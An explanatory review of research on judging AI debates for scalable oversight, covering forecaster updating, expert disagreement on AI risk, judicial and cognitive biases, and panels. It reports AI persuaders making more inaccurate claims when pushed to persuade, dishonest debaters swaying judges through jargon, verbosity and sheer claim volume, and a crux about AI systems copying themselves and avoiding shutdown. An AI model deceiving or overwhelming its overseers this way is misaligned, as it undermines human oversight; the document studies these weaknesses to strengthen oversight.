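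The most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. The average person made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and moved about 20 percentage points at each revision. Each season, the tournament named the top 2% of forecasters *superforecasters* and put them into teams, where they made about five forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. Forecasters who often re-entered their old number were slightly less accurate than others.

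Small steps were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, so this result doesn't amount to advice to move cautiously. People who started close to the truth had less need to move, and step size was much more strongly related to the accuracy of first forecasts than of last ones. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started out no more accurate than other people and ended up clearly more accurate.

Atanasov and colleagues also simulated the effect of everyone making bigger or smaller revisions. Making them 20–30% bigger would have improved the average accuracy score of final forecasts by only 0.3%, so these forecasters were revising by about the right amount, and if anything slightly too little.

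Frequent reconsideration is the habit worth copying. Most daily news about, say, whether a president will leave office is weak evidence and justifies only a small revision. But a debate can produce one verified document that settles the matter, and a judge who moves only 11 percentage points in response has revised too little.

### Months of argument about human extinction

The closest thing to a prolonged expert debate is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They estimated the chance that each danger would destroy humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

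According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants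 also overestimated how worried others would be.

That explanation is plausible, but several participants described more ordinary problems with the tournament in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another commenter gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Perhaps participants hadn't argued enough to be persuaded.

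FRI tested this possibility in a follow-up in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 who were seriously concerned. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls, mostly with a moderator.

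| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 (and 1 who corrected a typo) | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% on the log-odds scale. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. Some of this movement had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI shortly after the release of GPT-4.

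### Why the two groups stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what that side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The groups' disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

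Arithmetic partly explains this. If a coherent person expected their estimate to rise or fall on average, they would change it now. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Very low estimates should usually stay low, so the sceptics' failure to move isn't enough to show that they were entrenched.

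The groups disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and they gave theoretical arguments more weight. A debater can't persuade people by adding arguments of a kind they already discount.

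Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement came from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. They found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. They think this is more likely to reflect trust in the peers' reasoning than a wish to conform.

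Later events haven't shown which group should have revised its beliefs. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Domain experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. But forecasters' accuracy across the 38 questions was unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was.

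Experts may revise their beliefs more readily when the argument leads to new data. In an adversarial collaboration between scientists, opponents typically design and run a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had done this whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave complicated answers, for example that each theory had evolved a bit. These are self-reports of belief change, which can be unreliable, as the death penalty experiments showed.

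The FRI projects are discouraging for anyone who hopes that experts will converge if they argue long enough, but they differ from a debate before a judge because every participant was both an advocate and a judge. The organisers of the second project had also selected people for their disagreement. An engineer judging a debate about a bridge on which they have published no opinion has less to defend. It would have been useful to show the exchanges to informed people who hadn't yet taken a side and see which way their views moved.

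### People who judge for a living

Court judges are a different kind of expert, trained and practiced in deciding between opposing arguments. Dan Kahan, whose finding about numeracy and political bias fared badly in replications, led a more encouraging experiment on them. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016) compared 253 sitting judges with lawyers, law students and 800 members of the public. Participants decided how a law applied to cases designed to arouse political sympathies.

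The public's answers followed their cultural and political values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers didn't. Law students were only a little less biased than the public. The same judges were as divided as the public over climate change and legalising marijuana, so professional training seems to have limited bias on the questions it covered without making judges impartial in general. The law students' results suggest that a few courses aren't enough to limit this bias, although people who become judges may also differ from others before they are trained.

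Legal experience gives less protection against other errors. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 federal magistrate judges how much they would award a badly injured plaintiff. Some judges first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was plainly meritless, but these judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. Psychologists call this tendency to keep estimates close to a number already seen *anchoring*.

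In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), the same three researchers found that judges often couldn't disregard information they were legally required to ignore, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client. They did disregard a confession the police obtained improperly. The failures resemble the continued influence effect of refuted claims. A debater could try to exploit either weakness, by naming an extreme figure early or by making a claim the opponent is sure to refute.

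Professional judges seem less inclined than most chatbot users to accept a machine's answer. Some American courts give judges a computed score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, because judges often override them. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, followed most of a chatbot's wrong advice.

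There is little evidence on when overriding a score improves a judge's decision. Judges may know something relevant that isn't in the data, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse, but tiredness or a defendant's manner can also sway them. The scores are also fairly weak evidence. One review of pretrial tools found that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend or miss court had between a 64% and 73% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Even an ideal judge wouldn't change a decision much because of such a score, particularly since a sentence also depends on aims other than prediction, such as deterrence.

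### What a specialist would bring to a debate

Very few experiments, if any, have tested domain experts as judges of AI debates. The human judges in the debates discussed so far were students, researchers, online workers and other people without special knowledge of the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* deliberately recruited non-experts, because oversight is hardest when people must assess matters outside their expertise. That is a good reason to study lay judges, but the value of specialists remains unknown. AI developers could afford to hire some.

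Suppose the argument for the true answer is technical. Someone who can follow it gives it a likelihood ratio of 12, but the clerk gives it only 1.5. The argument for the false answer rests on a plausible mistake. The clerk gives that argument a ratio of 2, while a specialist recognizes the mistake and gives the argument no weight.

| Judge | Starting belief in true answer | Final belief in true answer |
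|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 50% | 43% |
| Specialist with no prior opinion | 50% | 92% |
| Specialist who shares a mistaken consensus | 10% | 57% |
| The same specialist, giving evidence half weight | 10% | 28% |

The third judge reaches the right verdict despite a strong and mistaken prior, because understanding the evidence more than makes up for it. Only the specialist who also underweights the evidence does worse than the clerk. If the technical case were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 8 for example, the mistaken prior would lead to the wrong verdict even without entrenchment.

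The most useful expert skill is probably the ability to check whether a step in an argument follows, whether a source is reliable, and whether two documents rest on the same evidence. A specialist would also know what other evidence should exist if an answer were true, and could ask for it. A clerk, for example, might not know that pier repairs normally leave a completion certificate. Practice at separating a question from its political associations should also help, but Kahan's results suggest that judges can't rely on it outside their own field.

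The worrying habits are those Tetlock recorded, such as treating each failed prediction as an exception, and the separate habit of dismissing any unfamiliar kind of argument. Such dismissal could be especially harmful in debates with very capable AI systems, whose best arguments may not resemble those specialists are used to.

Tetlock's method could show how common these habits are among debate judges. Before a debate, an experimenter would ask specialist and lay judges how likely certain findings would be under each answer. Some of those findings would then come up during the debate, and the experimenter would compare each judge's change in log-odds with the change implied by their earlier estimates. This would distinguish specialists who moved little because they considered the findings weak evidence from those who moved much less than their own estimates implied.

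## Fluent, long, technical and early arguments

A debater's delivery can sway even a judge who weighs the evidence correctly. In the log-odds formula, the presentation term covers all such influences. Psychologists have studied several possible influences, including ease of reading, repetition and technical language. Only some of their best-known findings have held up.

### Easy reading and repetition

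*Processing fluency* is how easily a person reads or understands a statement, and people can mistake it for a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others were in paler colours that were harder to read. The students called the paler statements true about as often as chance predicts, and the clearer ones more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If half of people accepted the paler statements, an effect of that size would mean that about 55% accepted the clearer ones.

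Repetition has a larger effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate how true obscure claims seemed, such as that when a Malaysian man is jailed for drunkenness, his wife is jailed too. Two and four weeks later, the same people rated a mix of new and repeated claims, and gave the repeated ones higher ratings whether or not they were true. The usual explanation of this *illusory truth effect* is that familiar statements are easier to process. Later researchers found the effect even for statements that contradicted what people already knew.

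A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the repetition effect at about half a standard deviation. The newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, its estimate is 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. With an effect of that size, if half of people accepted a new statement, about 64% would accept a repeated one. Results varied a good deal between studies, partly with the type of statement and the instructions people had when they first saw it.

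*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Whether a story is true therefore affects its rating about three times as much as repetition affects the rating of a trivia statement. But people judging news can draw on what they know about the world, while a debate judge may know nothing about the subject.

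Familiarity backfire seems too rare for the honest debater to lose much by restating a false claim to deny it. It would be more worrying if a debater could gain by restating a point the opponent had already answered. Typical repetition experiments don't show whether this happens, because they use isolated facts that nobody disputes.

People seem to learn from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports that the effect reversed after a learning phase in which those statements tended to be false. Ease is a reasonable cue in everyday life, since a claim we have met many times is probably true more often than one somebody has just made up. But it doesn't help a judge in a debate between two copies of a language model, which can write equally smooth prose for either answer.

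Even if easy reading makes people credulous, overseers shouldn't expect a hard-to-read transcript to make judges reason better. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported that students did better on trick questions when the type was hard to read. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment, which had 40 participants, with sixteen attempts to repeat it. They found that the hard type slowed people down a little but had no effect on the number of right answers.

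### Technical language that explains nothing

The research on irrelevant neuroscience suggests that technical language makes an argument more convincing, even though it is usually harder to read than plain language. Lower fluency alone would be expected to make the argument less convincing.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some were good explanations that psychologists accept, and others were bad ones that mostly restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned the brain in a way that added nothing to the logic. Laypeople and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad, but neuroscientists did not.

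Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated this result, and Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found something similar in other sciences when an explanation referred to a more basic science. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) tested a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes an article more convincing. In ten experiments with almost 2,000 people, they found that the pictures had little or no effect.

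A 2015 follow-up by Weisberg and two colleagues is closer to a debate, because participants chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In the same series of experiments, people also preferred longer explanations, and length and neuroscience had separate effects.

It is less clear how much this affects verdicts. Bennett and McLaughlin's (2024) meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a modest overall effect, which was stronger for people's ratings of their satisfaction or understanding than for mock jury verdicts. A clerk might therefore enjoy an argument full of engineering terms and still vote against it.

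### Detective stories with one side altered

The most direct test of how presentation affects AI debates is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University. They had language models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the original story had suspected. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

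The judges hadn't read the stories. They read a factual opening, an argument and a rebuttal from each side, then chose a suspect, and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly. Each story had one unaltered debate and sixteen in which the researchers had altered one side's presentation. The four types of alteration were anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon and verbosity. The researchers applied each type equally often to the culprit's accuser and to the innocent suspect's accuser. The analysis covers 369 people, each of whom judged one debate.

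On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The estimates for single types ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and nothing suggests that the types differ. Only about 75 people judged each type, so the experiment can't show which types work. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so people may have been responding partly to content.

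If about equal numbers of people saw each side altered, the published totals imply that judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the alteration favoured the true answer and 43% when it favoured the false one. They were right 51% of the time in unaltered debates, so the alterations seem to have helped honest and dishonest debaters about equally.

The debates also helped little. Across all conditions, judges were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Presentation changes the most verdicts when the evidence leaves people undecided. The shift multiplied the odds of choosing the altered side by about 1.44. If the evidence had been clear enough for 90% of judges to choose correctly, the same change in odds would have reduced that to 86%.

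### Screened debates and fixed replies

Before using an altered debate, Liu and colleagues showed it to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched towards the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overestimate the effect of jargon or verbosity in an ordinary argument. The screening makes the experiment more relevant to debaters trained to win, which may also learn to keep whatever works. But screening with human judges instead might have found alterations that affected people more.

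The opponent's turns were also the same in the altered debates as in the unaltered one, so when one side committed a fallacy, the other never pointed it out. Keeping those turns fixed ensures that any change in verdicts comes from the altered side's text, but it removes the opponent who attacks what was actually written, which debate is supposed to supply. The experiment shows that judges respond to presentation when another debater is present, but not that they would still do so after that debater had objected.

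Oddly, compared with the unaltered debates, the whole average effect came from altering the second speaker's argument. In unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect. That share was 50% when the researchers altered the second speaker's argument and 67% when they altered the first speaker's, so altering the first speaker's argument gained that side nothing. The lopsidedness may be chance, because only 72 people judged an unaltered debate, and a rough test gives a p-value of about .06. The average doesn't depend much on those 72 people, since it is half the gap between the 67% and the 50%.

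After voting, the judges said whether they had noticed biased argument and on which side. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 88 correctly identified the altered side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). Noticing the bias may have protected these judges from it, or the causation could run the other way, because someone who has just voted against a debater may be more inclined to call that debater biased.

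Other results also make noticing bias look less useful. People reported bias in 49% of the unaltered debates and 55% of the altered ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Those who identified the altered side were no more accurate than the rest (52% versus 51%), as we would expect if the alterations had helped true and false answers equally. Judges who said they already knew the type of bias were just as likely as other judges to vote for the altered side.

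Judges who based their decision on physical evidence did better, with 77% right compared with 46% of the others. Most of these judges, who relied on physical evidence, had read one of the two stories that people found easier. The difference was clearest in the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those 16 had concluded that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his large pockets. But presentation still affected the judges who relied on physical evidence, who chose the altered side 69% of the time across the altered debates.

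### The first speaker's apparent advantage

Liu and colleagues also report a large order effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

To balance the order, the researchers had the culprit's accuser speak first in two stories and second in the other two. They never reversed the order within a story, so the effect of speaking first can't be separated from the stories' difficulty. The table shows how often judges were right about each story, counting only those who explained their decision. The last column shows how many of the six AI judges were right about the unaltered debate.

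| Story | Who spoke first | People right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | Culprit's accuser | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The diamond necklace | Culprit's accuser | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The missing briefcase | Innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 3 of 6 |

Of the four stories, people did best on the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would have a one in six chance of both being in that group. The paper's p-value, below .001, is based on a sample of 369 judges, but for testing the effect of order, the sample is closer to four stories.

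The AI judges provide weak evidence that the order effect is real. They did slightly worse on the first two stories than on the other two, so the first two debates weren't obviously easier. But there were only six models, and the stories that are hard for models may not be the ones that are hard for people. The main result isn't confounded by story difficulty, because the researchers altered each side equally often within every story.

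A first-speaker advantage would also contrast with Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, where judging item by item favoured whichever side went last. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues asked for only one verdict, at the end. Judges could take a story from an early account of the crime and fit everything they read later into it.

AI judges have shown the opposite preference. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker could answer the opponent's latest argument in every round and had the last word. The questions had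 no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the preference made verdicts less accurate.

Whether judges favor the earlier or the later argument, an experimenter can remove most of the effect by having the debaters write simultaneously, as Khan and colleagues did, and showing their turns in random order. One argument still has to appear above the other in the transcript, but the same side no longer always gets the advantage.

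### More claims, and more of them wrong

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use. Another approach is to have language models try many methods of persuasion and see what the successful conversations have in common. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

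The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence. Models told to give facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

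The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for much of the difference in persuasiveness between the eight strategies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. A model that gives more facts may also differ in other ways, such as sounding better informed.

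Gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would persuade best and used it to choose among at least twelve drafts. For the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points from a starting level of 7.3, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Khan and colleagues used much the same method to make their debaters more persuasive.

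False claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. The false claims more likely arose because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones. A judge who can't check the claims is no better off than if the model were lying deliberately.

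A later experiment provides stronger evidence that quantity matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The models were more persuasive than every human group. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

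The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and, in some conversations, limited the AI's messages to roughly human length and speed. The unrestricted AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than the coached debaters. Under the limits, the difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Slower, shorter messages also give the reader more time to think of objections, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result.

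People in these conversations were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Most of the effect on opinions wore off within ten months, but that would not help a debate judge, who votes immediately.

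### When an opponent can answer

In both sets of persuasion experiments, nobody argued the other side. A debate opponent can point out false claims that the judge would have missed and make as many claims of its own. If the two debaters are copies of one model with the same word limit, much of the advantage from length, speed and polish should cancel out. The neuroscience experiments support this, since people usually chose the better explanation unless only the worse one contained neuroscience.

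The debates about science fiction stories are also encouraging, because few of the wrong verdicts were due to style and more persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate. But those debaters could answer with verified quotations, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges had only the debaters' accounts of the story.

Equal word limits don't fully solve the problem of quantity, because making a claim usually takes fewer words than refuting it. Suppose both debaters on the bridge question have 150 words, and the dishonest one makes ten claims of 15 words each. If the honest one needs 50 words to refute a claim, it can refute only three and has no words left for the engineer's letter. If the clerk lets each of the seven unanswered claims multiply the odds of "safe" by 1.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.6.

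The clerk can avoid this by treating the three exposed claims as a sample of the ten. If the honest debater chose them as the weakest, they are weaker evidence about the other seven than three randomly chosen claims would be, but the clerk should still trust those seven less than before. Judges already do something like this when they catch an obvious lie, though perhaps not when a false claim looks like an honest mistake.

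When both debaters use the same technique, their advantages cancel, but the technique still causes problems. If each makes 37 claims, neither gains an advantage from the number, but the clerk has 74 claims to consider and time to check perhaps five. The verdict then depends more on which five the clerk happens to choose. Tighter word limits reduce the load, but they disadvantage true answers that take longer to explain.

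## Panels, judge training and other aids to better judging

If a clerk has 74 claims to consider and time to check only five, an overseer could add more clerks, train the clerk or change how the clerk works. There is some reason for optimism about this, since according to one well-known psychological theory, people are better at judging others' arguments than at finding fault with their own.

### Reasoning as a social skill

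Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate the reasons others give them. On this argumentative theory, confirmation bias is a normal part of making a case, since someone who wants to persuade has little use for objections to their own view. The same person should be more demanding of other people's arguments. Debate divides the work similarly, since each debater searches for arguments on one side and the judge only has to evaluate them.

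Some of the best evidence that group discussion improves reasoning comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10% to 20% of people solve such puzzles alone, but in an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), 70% to 80% did so after discussing the task in small groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller difference, with 9% right alone and 50% in groups.

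Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, the others usually accept the right answer. But the member who understands it may also be the most confident, and the others may be giving in to that confidence. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this without a group. They gave 42 students three trick questions, including this one: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) Each student answered, then read a short printed argument that another student had given.

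Students with a wrong answer switched 45% of the time when they read an argument for the right one, and no student with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In later experiments, the least confident people were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident.

People seem to need the argument as well as the answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

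### Questions that no argument can settle

Anyone can check the answers to these puzzles after hearing the right argument. If the bat costs $1.05 and the ball costs 5 cents, they add up to $1.10 and differ by $1. On questions that depend more on judgement, such as estimates, people give more weight to whoever sounds sure.

Confidence can mislead people even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs solve easy math problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

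Debates vary in how far an argument can settle the question. A verified quotation from a story can settle a question much as the arithmetic settles the bat-and-ball problem, but judges had nothing comparable to check in the debates about obscure technologies.

The students' false arguments were also honest mistakes, and a capable AI debater would presumably write more persuasive false arguments. The students who got the right answer had usually worked it out, which made them hard to mislead, whereas a debate judge who starts with the right answer may only have guessed it and so be easier to sway.

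Group discussion can also make judgments worse. Mercier and Sperber explain that if everyone already agrees, members can offer reasons for the shared view without being criticised, so the group becomes more extreme. Three clerks who all think the bridge is safe, for example, would probably become more certain of it. When members disagree, discussion often brings them closer together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* gives a similar condition for useful discussion, which is that members should want the same outcome but disagree about something.

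### When a majority vote helps

Judges can also vote without talking to each other. If three judges each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The p³ term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the other term covers the three ways in which exactly two can be right. The majority is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The table shows the results for larger panels.

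| Accuracy of each judge | 1 judge | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 59% | 54% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the average judge is also right 60% of the time, but half the questions mislead most people. Voting nearly eliminates mistakes on the easy questions but makes them nearly certain on the misleading ones, so bigger panels do worse overall. An overseer who knows only that judges average 60% therefore can't tell whether a panel will help.

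AI judges' errors are strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this correlation in juries made up of copies of one model, on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors). On one test, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Under the paper's statistical model, three judges who are each right 60% of the time would have a joint accuracy of just over 60% even at a correlation of 0.66. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent voters would have.

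UK AISI lists pooling people's judgements, and letting raters discuss them first, among its open research problems. The institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) points out that repeating a question can remove random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the case for the bridge depends on many small judgements by clerks, and we think at most 1% of them are wrong but don't know which. The post proposes letting the debater attacking the case overrule any judgements it chooses, up to that 1%. If the case survives, it didn't depend on any set of errors that small.

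However, a true case can also lose if it depends on a few crucial judgements. The 1% error rate may also hold only for ordinary questions, and debaters can steer towards unusual ones that clerks get wrong far more often. The proposal is theoretical, and choosing the right limit would require experiments on people.

### Panels assembled after the debates

The closest test of human panels is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the experiment on obscure technologies. Carro and colleagues simulated panels using individual verdicts from three of their experiments. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted.

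| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were significant (p = .028), but they come from comparing the same panels before and after a debate, so they don't measure a panel's advantage over one judge. The published rates at which the 216 individual judges changed their verdicts imply that their accuracy also rose, by 13 points.

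Majority voting can explain why groups gained more than individuals. If individual accuracy rose from 45% to 58%, the accuracy of three judges voting independently would rise from about 43% to 62%, almost exactly the observed result. Voting would make a group less accurate than a single judge before the debate, when most judges were wrong, and more accurate afterwards. If this explanation is right, panels were only about four points more accurate than single judges after a debate.

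The percentages make the benefit of weighting votes by confidence look larger than it was. The weighted vote was right for 47 groups and the simple majority for 45.

Panels had no apparent advantage over single judges in overcoming shared misconceptions. In half the groups, most members held the false general view, such as the belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. These groups were right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards, while single judges with the false view had reached 44% in the main debate experiment. Groups whose majority held the true general view reached 83%, compared with 70% for single judges with that view. The samples are small and overlap, but the results fit the pattern expected from majority voting.

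An overseer might therefore choose judges who are likely to make different mistakes, for example by mixing people with opposing outlooks or from different professions. This would help only if enough of them could recognise the better case, and people from different backgrounds can still share a misconception about a subject such as black holes.

### Discussion after the debate

Carro and colleagues also had some judges join text chats after reading a debate and voting. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. The 127 judges were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six people changed from wrong to right, and seven changed from right to wrong. Even so, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

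In another experiment, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, one assigned to each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose by five points.

These discussions presumably failed to bring the judges to the right answer because nobody could demonstrate that it was right. The judges had all read the same debate and had no source to look up the answer in. Discussion might help more if each clerk had checked different pages of the bridge file, since they would then have something new to tell each other.

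Conformity can make panels of AI judges less accurate. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false general views and had them discuss the debates in groups of three. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

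Seven-member panels with different models and personas did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The design can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Requiring a unanimous verdict looks like a poor way to run a panel.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

An overseer could discard verdicts from judges who are unsure instead of adding judges. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. The discarded verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time.

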